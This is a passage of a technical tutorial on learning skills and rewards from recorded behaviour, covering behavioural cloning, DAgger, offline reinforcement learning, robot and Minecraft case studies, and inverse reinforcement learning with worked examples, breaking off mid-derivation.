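# Learning skills and rewards from recorded behaviour, and how this complements learning from human comparisons

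## What kinds of behaviour data are there, and what can be learned from them?

In learning from behaviour, a machine learning system works out how to do a task from records of people or other agents acting, or from people's judgements of such records. The usual alternative is to write the goal as a formula and have the machine search for behaviour that scores well on it. A video game's score can serve as this formula, but most tasks have no such score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express either goal as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula may score highly without doing what people wanted. Researchers in robotics, games and language modelling have therefore used what people do and choose as evidence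 of the goal.

### Basic terms

A household robot carries cups from a kitchen counter to a table across the room, with a rug in between. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether it holds a cup, and whether the rug is clean. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as stepping left or opening its gripper. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *dynamics* are the way the world responds to actions.

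A *reward function* scores each step, and the *return* is the sum of these scores over a trajectory. Suppose the robot earns 10 on the step that puts the cup on the table, loses 1 for every step on the rug, and earns 0 otherwise. A direct route of five steps, two of them on the rug, has a return of 8, while an eight-step detour around the rug has a return of 10.

Many systems also apply a *discount*, which makes later rewards count for less. They multiply the reward at step t (counting from zero) by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ can matter a good deal. With γ = 0.9, and the rug under the second and third steps of the direct route, that route has a return of 4.85 and the detour 4.78, so the order flips although the penalty for the rug is the same as before. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error search for a policy π with the highest expected return, which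 Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t and R is the reward function.

### Six kinds of data

| Kind of data | What the record holds | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | States and actions of someone doing the task on purpose | Perform the task, often through the robot's own controls |
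| Unlabelled logs | States and actions from any past operation, good or bad | Little beyond keeping the files |
| Play | States and actions of someone steering the robot out of curiosity | Operate the robot, with no set task |
| Video without actions | Images of someone acting, but no robot commands | Act in front of a camera |
| Examples of success | Single states in which the task is complete | Produce or find finished results |
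| Comparisons | Two behaviours and a verdict on which is better | Watch and choose |

Good demonstrations are hard to collect. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robotics laboratory can easily vary the mass or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Even a skilled operator may demonstrate a task poorly. In a 2019 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues described asking people to steer a robot arm past an obstacle with a joystick. One user with extensive experience of controlling robots still produced a choppy path that fell short of the target, because the arm has many more joints than a joystick can control at once. A learner that treats such a recording as a correct demonstration learns the choppy movement as well.

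Logs are easy to collect because the machine produces them as it runs, but they don't show what the behaviour was for. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) distinguish recorded transitions, which show how the environment responds to actions, from separate data that specify the task. From a month of the cup robot's logs, a learner could work out that a cup falls when the gripper opens, but not whether anyone wanted it to fall.

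Play is deliberate, though it has no assigned task. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) describes a person who operates a robot remotely, thinks of a goal that seems interesting, picks one of several ways to reach it, and then moves on to another goal. Nobody has to cut the recording into tasks, label it or reset the scene. For the same collection time, the paper's play data covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as demonstrations of 18 tasks did, and 14.4 times as much as random movement. These figures come from one simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, so the ratios may well differ in a real kitchen.

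The variety of play also makes it hard to imitate. An operator can place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in, so recordings with the same start and goal can contain conflicting actions. *DreamFormer* (2026), a paper on robots that follow language instructions, still treats this as a central problem. Recording play also requires a person at the controls, so *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) used a small amount of human play to train a robot that could then generate more play by itself.

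Video can record human behaviour without a robot. For *MimicPlay* (2023), people handled objects freely with one hand while two calibrated cameras tracked the hand in three dimensions. Such data are fast to collect, but they contain no motor commands, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. The method therefore also needed a small amount of data from a remotely operated robot to learn low-level control.

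Examples of success drop the path altogether and keep only the outcome. For the cup robot, photographs of cups standing on the table would do. Eysenbach and colleagues note that people can supply such examples for tasks they do not know how to solve, by searching the internet for instance, or by using two arms where the robot has one. What the examples leave open is how reliable each outcome is as a sign of success. By Bayes' rule, the probability that state s solves the task is

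p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s).

The learner can estimate p(s | success) from examples of success, but not p(s), which is how often the user visits state s at all. Someone tidying a room might usually put things on a shelf at eye level, so most pictures of success would show that shelf. If the robot has mostly used low shelves, and it assumes the person visited each shelf as often as it does, it will conclude that the eye-level shelf is the better place.

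People can compare examples of behaviour that they can recognise but not perform, such as the movement of a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one in three to five seconds on average. They could also mark the clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. An experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. However, each comparison provides little information, and an agent has to produce the clips first.

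Other kinds of feedback include numerical ratings, corrections and descriptions of good or bad features, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) studies alongside demonstrations and comparisons.

### What a learner can extract

The most direct thing to learn from recorded behaviour is a policy. *Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. This requires recorded actions, so it does not apply directly to video or examples of success.

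A learner can also extract *skills* from recorded behaviour. A skill is a short, reusable stretch of behaviour, such as grasping a cup or stepping around an obstacle, that an agent can select with a single high-level choice. The recordings don't have to show the task that someone later wants done. For example, a robot that has learned from play how to open a drawer can use that skill when a person first asks for a cup that is in a drawer.

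A third thing that can be learned is a reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers it from observed behaviour, typically demonstrations, while *preference-based reward learning* fits it to comparisons. The resulting network, called a *reward model*, only scores behaviour, so a reinforcement learning algorithm still has to find a policy that scores well.

Finally, data can yield a *measure of progress*, a number for each state that rises as the task nears completion. Yu and colleagues explain that a reward given only at the goal is extremely sparse, because the learner receives no guidance before its first success. Scoring every state by its closeness to the goal is one remedy. Recorded behaviour can supply a better measure of closeness than distance in space, which is a crude guide if a chair stands between the robot and the table. For example, the score can be based on how long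 people usually took to finish from a given point.

### Why infer a reward instead of a policy?

Inferring a reward requires a second stage of learning to turn the reward into behaviour. One reason to do this is that the system can then do better than the demonstrator. Yu and colleagues observe that a system that only imitates is limited by the quantity and quality of the human data. If everyone who showed the cup robot its task was slow, a cloned policy would be slow too, whereas a reward that captured the aim of the task would let the robot find a quicker route.

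Inferring a reward does not bring this benefit automatically. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) points out that inverse reinforcement learning typically seeks a reward under which the demonstrator looks nearly optimal, and such a reward would favour the dawdling. The paper's method used demonstrations in approximate order from worse to better. On several Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, it often reached more than twice the performance of the best demonstration. A theorem in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) shows that the trained policy will outperform the demonstrator if, roughly, the demonstrator is poor enough, the error in the inferred reward is small enough, and the states the policy visits are close enough to those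 an optimal policy visits.

Another reason to learn a reward is to act in new settings. If someone moves the table, a policy cloned in the old layout may lead to the wrong place, but a reward for cups on the table and a clean rug still describes the task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that even a slight change in the dynamics is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. Fu, Luo and Levine support this with experiments in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where they recovered rewards that could train new policies under considerable changes in the environment.

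Later theory has qualified the claim, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the demonstrator, transfer is not guaranteed even to very similar dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for transfer to any dynamics, which requires demonstrations from at least two experts who share a reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics. Villin and colleagues accordingly write that a reward can transfer "in principle".

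People may also want to inspect the reward itself. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) list finding out what a natural system is optimising as one use of the method. In the cup example, a person could read the penalty for the rug and object to it before the robot moves. A reward model that is a large neural network has no such readable list of penalties, though a person can still give it trajectories and check which ones score higher.

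### From choices to rewards

Getting from behaviour to a reward takes an assumption about how people's rewards produce their behaviour, known as a *behavioural model*. The simplest would be that people always choose the best option, but then a single slip would be enough to rule out the true reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that much of the field fits a softer assumption, in which people choose better options more often:

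P(option) ∝ exp(β · return).

The probability of choosing an option is then exp(β · return) for that option, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the available options. β is called the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1.

The options a person chooses from differ between kinds of data. In a comparison, they are the two behaviours on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Nobody observes this set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get it wrong. For example, the joystick user could hardly have produced a smooth path, so a learner that counts one among his options will take his choppy path as evidence that he prefers choppiness. Play fits the model even less well if the learner assumes one fixed task, because the operator's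 goal keeps changing.

With only two options, A and B, the model becomes

P(A) = exp(β·R_A) / (exp(β·R_A) + exp(β·R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))),

where R_A and R_B are the two returns. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and is the standard model for comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other. Their version leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

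The cup robot's undiscounted return is 10 for the detour and 8 for the route over the rug. The difference is 2, so with β = 1 a person prefers the detour with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The probability falls to 73% with β = 0.5 and exceeds 99% with β = 3.

Reward learning runs this calculation in reverse. It starts from the answers people gave and adjusts the reward model, which estimates the unknown returns, until the formula assigns those answers high probability. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. If the model gives the detour 88% and the person picks it, the penalty is 0.13. If the person picks the rug, the penalty is 2.13, and training shifts the two returns towards each other. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 88% to about 84% and keeps one careless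 click from counting as overwhelming evidence.

For each kind of data, we can ask what we can learn from it about the task, what would remain unknown however much of it we had, and what a second kind would add. We begin with behavioural cloning because it uses recorded actions without inferring a reward.

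## How far does copying recorded actions go?

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem, so it needs no reward function, and the robot doesn't have to try anything out during training. Engineers have used it since the 1960s, and it is still the most common way to learn from demonstrations alone.

### Cloning as maximum likelihood

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the usual training objective as

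minimise Σᵢ Σₜ log( 1 / π(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ) ),

where i counts the demonstrations and t counts the steps in each. This is the same logarithmic penalty that reward learning applies to comparisons, here for the probability that the policy gave to each recorded action. Language models that learn from example responses minimise this loss too, with pieces of text in place of actions.

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, because the policy with the lowest total penalty also makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each next state. The world's probabilities are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy fits best, and the learner doesn't need to know them. If ten demonstrators stood at the edge of the rug and eight stepped left, the best-fitting policy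 steps left there with probability 80%.

The policy has to be able to represent different actions for the same situation. Suppose half the demonstrators passed a chair on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error will learn the average, and the robot will drive into the chair.

### Why small errors compound

The training penalty measures predictions only in states the demonstrators reached. Once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose every demonstrator carried the cup down the middle of a corridor. If the robot drifts towards the wall, its camera shows a view that is not in the data. The next prediction is then less reliable, so the robot may drift further.

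How much an error matters depends on whether the robot can recover from it. Take a task of 100 steps and a policy that makes an error with probability 0.001 at each step. If each error makes only one step fail and the robot then carries on as before, the expected number of failed steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Now suppose the robot cannot undo its first error, because the cup has broken, and that step and every later one fail. The probability that an error has occurred by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over the 100 steps gives about 4.9 expected failed steps, almost 50 times as many as with recovery. If the task grows to 200 steps, the expected number doubles to 0.2 with recovery but nearly quadruples to 18.8 without it.

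*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general result. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert in states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is 10 in the example, so the 4.9 is within it. In some problems the extra penalty does grow with the square of T, so no better bound of this kind holds in general.

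A better bound holds if ε is instead the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. Skill models, which select a whole stretch of behaviour at once, can also help by reducing the number of decisions that might go wrong.

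### DAgger

Demonstrations say little about the states that a learner reaches by mistake, because a good demonstrator rarely visits them. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to collect the expert's actions in those states:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones a first policy from the recordings.
2. This policy performs the task while the system records the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
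3. The expert says what they would have done in each of these states.
4. The learner adds the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions during step 2. Otherwise a poor first policy may fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

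Ross and colleagues tested this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller was trained to steer from a shrunken image of the game. Cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, using one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

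In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller had no example of what to do when Mario stood right against one, and he often stayed there until time ran out. The DAgger controllers also got stuck in early rounds, but they were then trained on the expert's actions for those positions and learned to jump free.

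The drawback of DAgger is that it is hard to use with a human expert. A planning program can answer thousands of queries, but a person has to judge the right action in situations they did not steer into, some of which may be unsafe to create. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of driving, where researchers may not be able to put a human driver in the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into.

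### When is plain cloning enough?

For more than a decade, the T² bound was a standard argument for keeping an expert available during training. Foster and colleagues showed that the argument is weaker than it looked. The older bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more recorded actions, and a policy that uses the same network at every step can learn from all of them.

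Their analysis therefore considers the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole trajectory. Suppose the expert is deterministic, so that they always act the same way in the same state. With n demonstrations, this probability is then at most a constant divided by n, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the task as long as the set of candidate policies stays the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in expected return is at most

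8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses from. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the only reward is a fixed amount at the end, the bound does not grow with T at all.

In the broken cup example, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps was about 10%. If that chance stays the same for a 200-step task, and errors are spread evenly, the error rate per step falls to 0.0005. The expected cost then rises from 4.9 to 9.7, whereas it would rise to 18.8 if the error rate per step stayed the same.

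This result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's and that the same parameters are used at every step. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic penalty returns. The penalty can also return if no candidate policy matches the expert. If the expert is stochastic, meaning it may act differently in the same state on different occasions, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with T² in the worst case. DAgger cannot avoid this T² growth, because the proof also covers methods that query the expert during training.

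Human demonstrations probably fall outside the most favourable case. People vary their actions, and a network that receives a camera image lacks some of what the person saw and knew. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues used neural networks as experts and gave the imitator the same architecture, so it could represent the expert's policy. The imitator's shortfall did not grow noticeably with the length of the task for a simulated two-legged walker or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. In the kart experiment, a linear controller on a small image could hardly have matched a human driver exactly, which may partly explain why extra laps did not help.

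Corrections can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, while the second repairs any mistake and is easy to learn. Cloning has to reproduce the complicated pattern, but DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the repair. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that a learner can perform well without matching the expert.

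### Copying the wrong cue

Cloning can fail even when its predictions on new recordings are excellent. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard hidden. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until something else applies the brake, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second network drives better because it can't learn to rely on the light.

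This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. The most common cue of this kind is the previous action. Suppose a driver changes pedals at 20 of the 1,000 moments in a recording. A policy that always repeats the last action would be right 98% of the time, but it would never start to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

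De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the policy could observe. These policies needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as ordinary ones, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could observe the previous action had a lower prediction error on unseen demonstrations than the ordinary policy, but it scored worse when it played.

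They also point to other researchers' earlier driving results from a simulator based on Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted the driver's actions better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when the networks drove, the one that received the past path covered only about half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, but it also needed more interventions, 2.9 against 1.3.

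A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a cloned policy works. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes agents that have a low training loss but perform poorly once they act on their own. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because they cannot separate a cue from a cause if the two always occur together.

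Separating them usually takes some kind of experiment. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then look for the right subset by running the resulting policies and comparing their returns, or by asking an expert about the states where the policies disagree most. Pfrommer and colleagues choose the state in which a recording starts, and their method needs neither a reward nor an expert to question. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* targets only the previous action, and because this misleading cue is known in advance, the method can work from recordings alone.

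### Logs of mixed quality

The quality of the data limits any cloned policy, especially one cloned from logs, which may contain more failures than successes. *Offline reinforcement learning* adds reward labels to the log and uses them to find a policy better than the recorded behaviour, without new interaction.

Suppose the cup robot's log contains two trajectories, and both reach a chair halfway across the room. In one, the robot walks around the rug to the chair, then turns back, takes three steps on the rug and never delivers the cup. In the other, it takes six steps on the rug to reach the chair, then delivers the cup along a clear path. As before, the robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step on the rug.

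| Trajectory | Counter to chair | After the chair | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot turns back | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Robot crosses the rug | −6 | 10 | 4 |
| Joined from the better halves | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A learner can find the joined route by estimating *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning estimates it from single steps:

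Q(s, a) = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. With γ = 1, heading for the table from the chair is worth 10 and turning back is worth −3, so the best value at the chair is 10. Working backwards, the detour from the counter is worth 0 + 10 = 10 and the route over the rug is worth −6 + 10 = 4. The learner therefore picks the detour and then the table, although no recorded trajectory did both. A policy that cloned both trajectories equally would earn 0.5 on average, and one that cloned only the better trajectory would earn 4. The two recordings do have to pass through the same state, or through states similar enough for the network to treat them alike.

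The maximum in this formula also causes the main difficulty. It covers every action the robot could take at the chair, including those that nobody tried, and the network's estimates for untried actions are guesses. Suppose there are five untried actions, each truly worth 8, and each estimate is wrong by +4 or −4 with equal probability. There is a 97% chance that at least one gets an estimate of 12, which beats the correct 10 for heading to the table. The maximum picks out that error, and the formula then passes it back to earlier states. A robot that could practise would try the action and find that it was worth less, but a robot learning offline never tries it, so the error stays uncorrected.

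One remedy is pessimism, where the learner assumes the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove how much data a pessimistic method needs when each trajectory has only one overall score. The amount grows with a coverage ratio, which measures how much more often the best policy takes an action in a state than the log does, at the point where the two differ most. If the best policy makes a certain turn in half its runs and the turn appears in 1% of logged runs, the ratio is at least 50. The guarantee then requires at least 50 times as many trajectories as with a ratio of 1. If the log never contains the turn, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. On some datasets, staying close to the data has such a strong effect that offline learning can solve a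 task even with the wrong reward.

Practical algorithms apply this caution in different ways. *Conservative Q-learning* adds a term to the training loss that lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises those for recorded actions. The policy then chooses an untried action only if its estimate is high enough despite this penalty. *Implicit Q-learning* avoids estimating untried actions. It estimates how good a state is from the better actions recorded there, so at the chair it would use only the 10 and the −3.

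*Advantage-weighted cloning* keeps the supervised training of behavioural cloning but gives better actions more weight. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the underlying result, which with λ for the strength of the constraint is

π̂(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( A(s, a) / λ ).

Here π_ref is the policy that produced the log, and A(s, a) is the *advantage*, or how much better action a is than π_ref's average in state s. The resulting policy π̂ best balances a high return against staying close to π_ref. At the chair, the log contains each action half the time, so the average value is 3.5 and the advantages are +6.5 and −6.5. The new policy heads for the table with probability 93% when λ = 5 and 66% when λ = 20. As λ grows further, the policy approaches plain cloning. An action that never occurs in the log has π_ref = 0, so its probability stays at zero however high its estimated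 advantage is.

### Robots that practise after copying

Current robot policies often start with cloning and then improve through practice. One example is π∗0.6, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence described in November 2025. This vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Its first training stage used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.

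For each new task, the company fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of that task and lets the robot attempt it. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong. This is a form of DAgger in which the human decides when to step in. A second network learns to predict a value that is lower when more steps remain until success, and very low for attempts that will fail. The system can estimate an action's advantage by comparing the network's predictions before and after the action.

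Advantage-weighted cloning would largely ignore the poor actions. Amin and colleagues instead train on all the data and add a text label to the model's input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. They always mark human corrections as positive. The model learns what both good and bad actions look like. During use, the system supplies the positive label to prompt the model for good actions.

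The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Practice more than doubled throughput in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the company measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

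Other experiments separate the effects of practice from those of human correction. When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any corrections. In another test, the earlier policy often folded the shirt with the collar facing the wrong way because of the shirt's starting position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues explain that corrections help with large mistakes but barely improve qualities such as speed, because even expert operators cannot intervene consistently enough.

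They also compared their method with advantage-weighted regression, a standard form of advantage-weighted cloning, on the same data. The regression policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. The company was testing its own method on a handful of tasks, so the results don't show which algorithm is better in general. The system still needed people to label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene between attempts.

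### An agent trained only on recordings

A robot can break things while practising, so getting the same improvement from recordings alone would be useful. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, attempted this in the video game Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

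Dreamer 4 first learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the next video frames from past frames and actions. It then clones the recorded actions for 20 tasks, such as obtaining particular items, and learns to predict the rewards. Finally, it improves the cloned policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so all the trial and error happens in predicted video. In this last stage, the training objective penalises the agent for moving away from the cloned policy, which serves as a *behavioural prior*. The researchers also avoided training the world model's predictions on clips selected for success, because it might then have predicted success too often.

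The agent played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. It crafted an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine diamonds, in 29% of episodes. A policy cloned from the same recordings, starting from Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model, did so in 11%. OpenAI's VPT, an older cloned agent trained on 270,000 hours of web video with automatically inferred actions, rarely got further than crafting sticks. Training inside the world model also made the agent faster and helped most with the hardest items.

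Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, or about seven times in 1,000. With a count this small, the true rate could easily be half or double that. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds without interacting with the game during training. Earlier agents found them by practising in the game itself, Dreamer 3 for 1,400 hours and a version of VPT for 194,000 hours. Dreamer 4's world model remembers only 9.6 seconds of play and sometimes incorrectly changes the items in the inventory.

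The experiments also suggest that the world model can learn about the game mostly from video without recorded actions. When the researchers kept all 2,541 hours of video but gave the model the actions for only 100 of them, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of the benefit on another.

Both systems relied on labels to determine what counted as success, rather than working it out from the recordings. Dreamer 4 took its rewards from event labels in the dataset, and a fixed sequence of prompts guided it through the intermediate tasks during the test. For π∗0.6, people judged every attempt. Without such labels, a learner would have to infer the reward from the demonstrations.

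## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. The early methods take the dynamics and the discount as known, so they only have to infer the reward. They also assume that the demonstrator acts well, or at least makes only random mistakes, but people have systematic biases that violate this assumption.

### Which rewards make the behaviour optimal?

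Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit an observed policy. Let R be a list of the reward in every state, and let a₁ be the action that the demonstrator takes in each state. The matrix P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state under a₁, and Pₐ holds the same probabilities for another action a. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), slightly simplified, the demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if

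(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in every row. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values, meaning the expected discounted return from each state if the demonstrator carries on in the same way. The condition therefore compares the states that a₁ leads to with the states that a leads to. On average, a₁ must lead to states at least as valuable.

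Suppose a robot can be in only two places, at the table or elsewhere on the floor, and at each step it chooses which one to be in next. The demonstrator always chooses the table. The condition then reduces to R(table) ≥ R(floor). Rewards of 10 for the table and 0 for the floor satisfy it, but so do 0 and −3, or 5 and 5. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition in any problem, because every state then has a value of zero and no action is better than another. The demonstrations therefore can't rule out that the demonstrator had no preference.

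To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell look for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by the largest margin. The learner maximises

Σₛ [ Q(s, a₁) − maxₐ≠ₐ₁ Q(s, a) ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to a limit on the size of each reward. Without the limit, the learner could increase the margin forever by multiplying all the rewards. The λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states. Since the whole problem is a linear programme, standard software can solve it efficiently.

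In the two-place example, with rewards limited to between −10 and 10 and λ = 0, this rule assigns a reward of 10 to the table and −10 to the floor, although nothing in the demonstrations showed that the floor was bad. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore presents the rule as a heuristic for avoiding uninformative answers, such as a reward of zero everywhere. How much of the true reward can be determined from behaviour is a separate question.

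In practice, a learner has some recorded trajectories instead of the demonstrator's full policy. Ng and Russell's algorithm for this case proposes a reward, finds a good policy for it, and then looks for a new reward under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far. In the Brown University lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) describes the algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

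### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a similar loop a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether the robot is on the rug. If φ(s) is the list of features and w the list of weights, then R(s) = w · φ(s), and the expected return of a policy π is

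E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π).

The list μ(π) contains the policy's *feature expectations*, which are its average discounted feature counts. Two policies with the same μ have the same return whatever the weights are. For instance, ignoring discounting, if demonstrators average 0.4 steps on the rug and one delivery per trip, a robot with the same averages gets the same return as they do, whether the penalty for each step on the rug is 1 or 100. If the two policies' lists are within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

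The algorithm brings the learner's counts close to the demonstrator's as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

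At the end, a person can choose one of the policies, or the system can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds needed grows roughly as k log k for k features, as does the number of demonstrations that suffices. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

They tested the method in a driving simulator on five driving styles, each demonstrated for two minutes. One style avoided collisions, and another hit as many cars as possible. In the latter, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The learned weights mostly made sense, but the guarantee covers only the policy's performance, not the weights. In one style the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, yet the learned reward gave collisions a slightly positive weight.

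### The maximum-entropy method

Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't favour any of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic way to choose. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average counts, their method takes the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the most evenly spread. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has the form

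P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ).

Here τ is a trajectory, f(τ) is the vector of its total feature counts, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. This is the noisy-choice model with β = 1, applied to whole trajectories.

The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If f_D is the demonstrator's average feature counts, the average log-probability of a demonstration is

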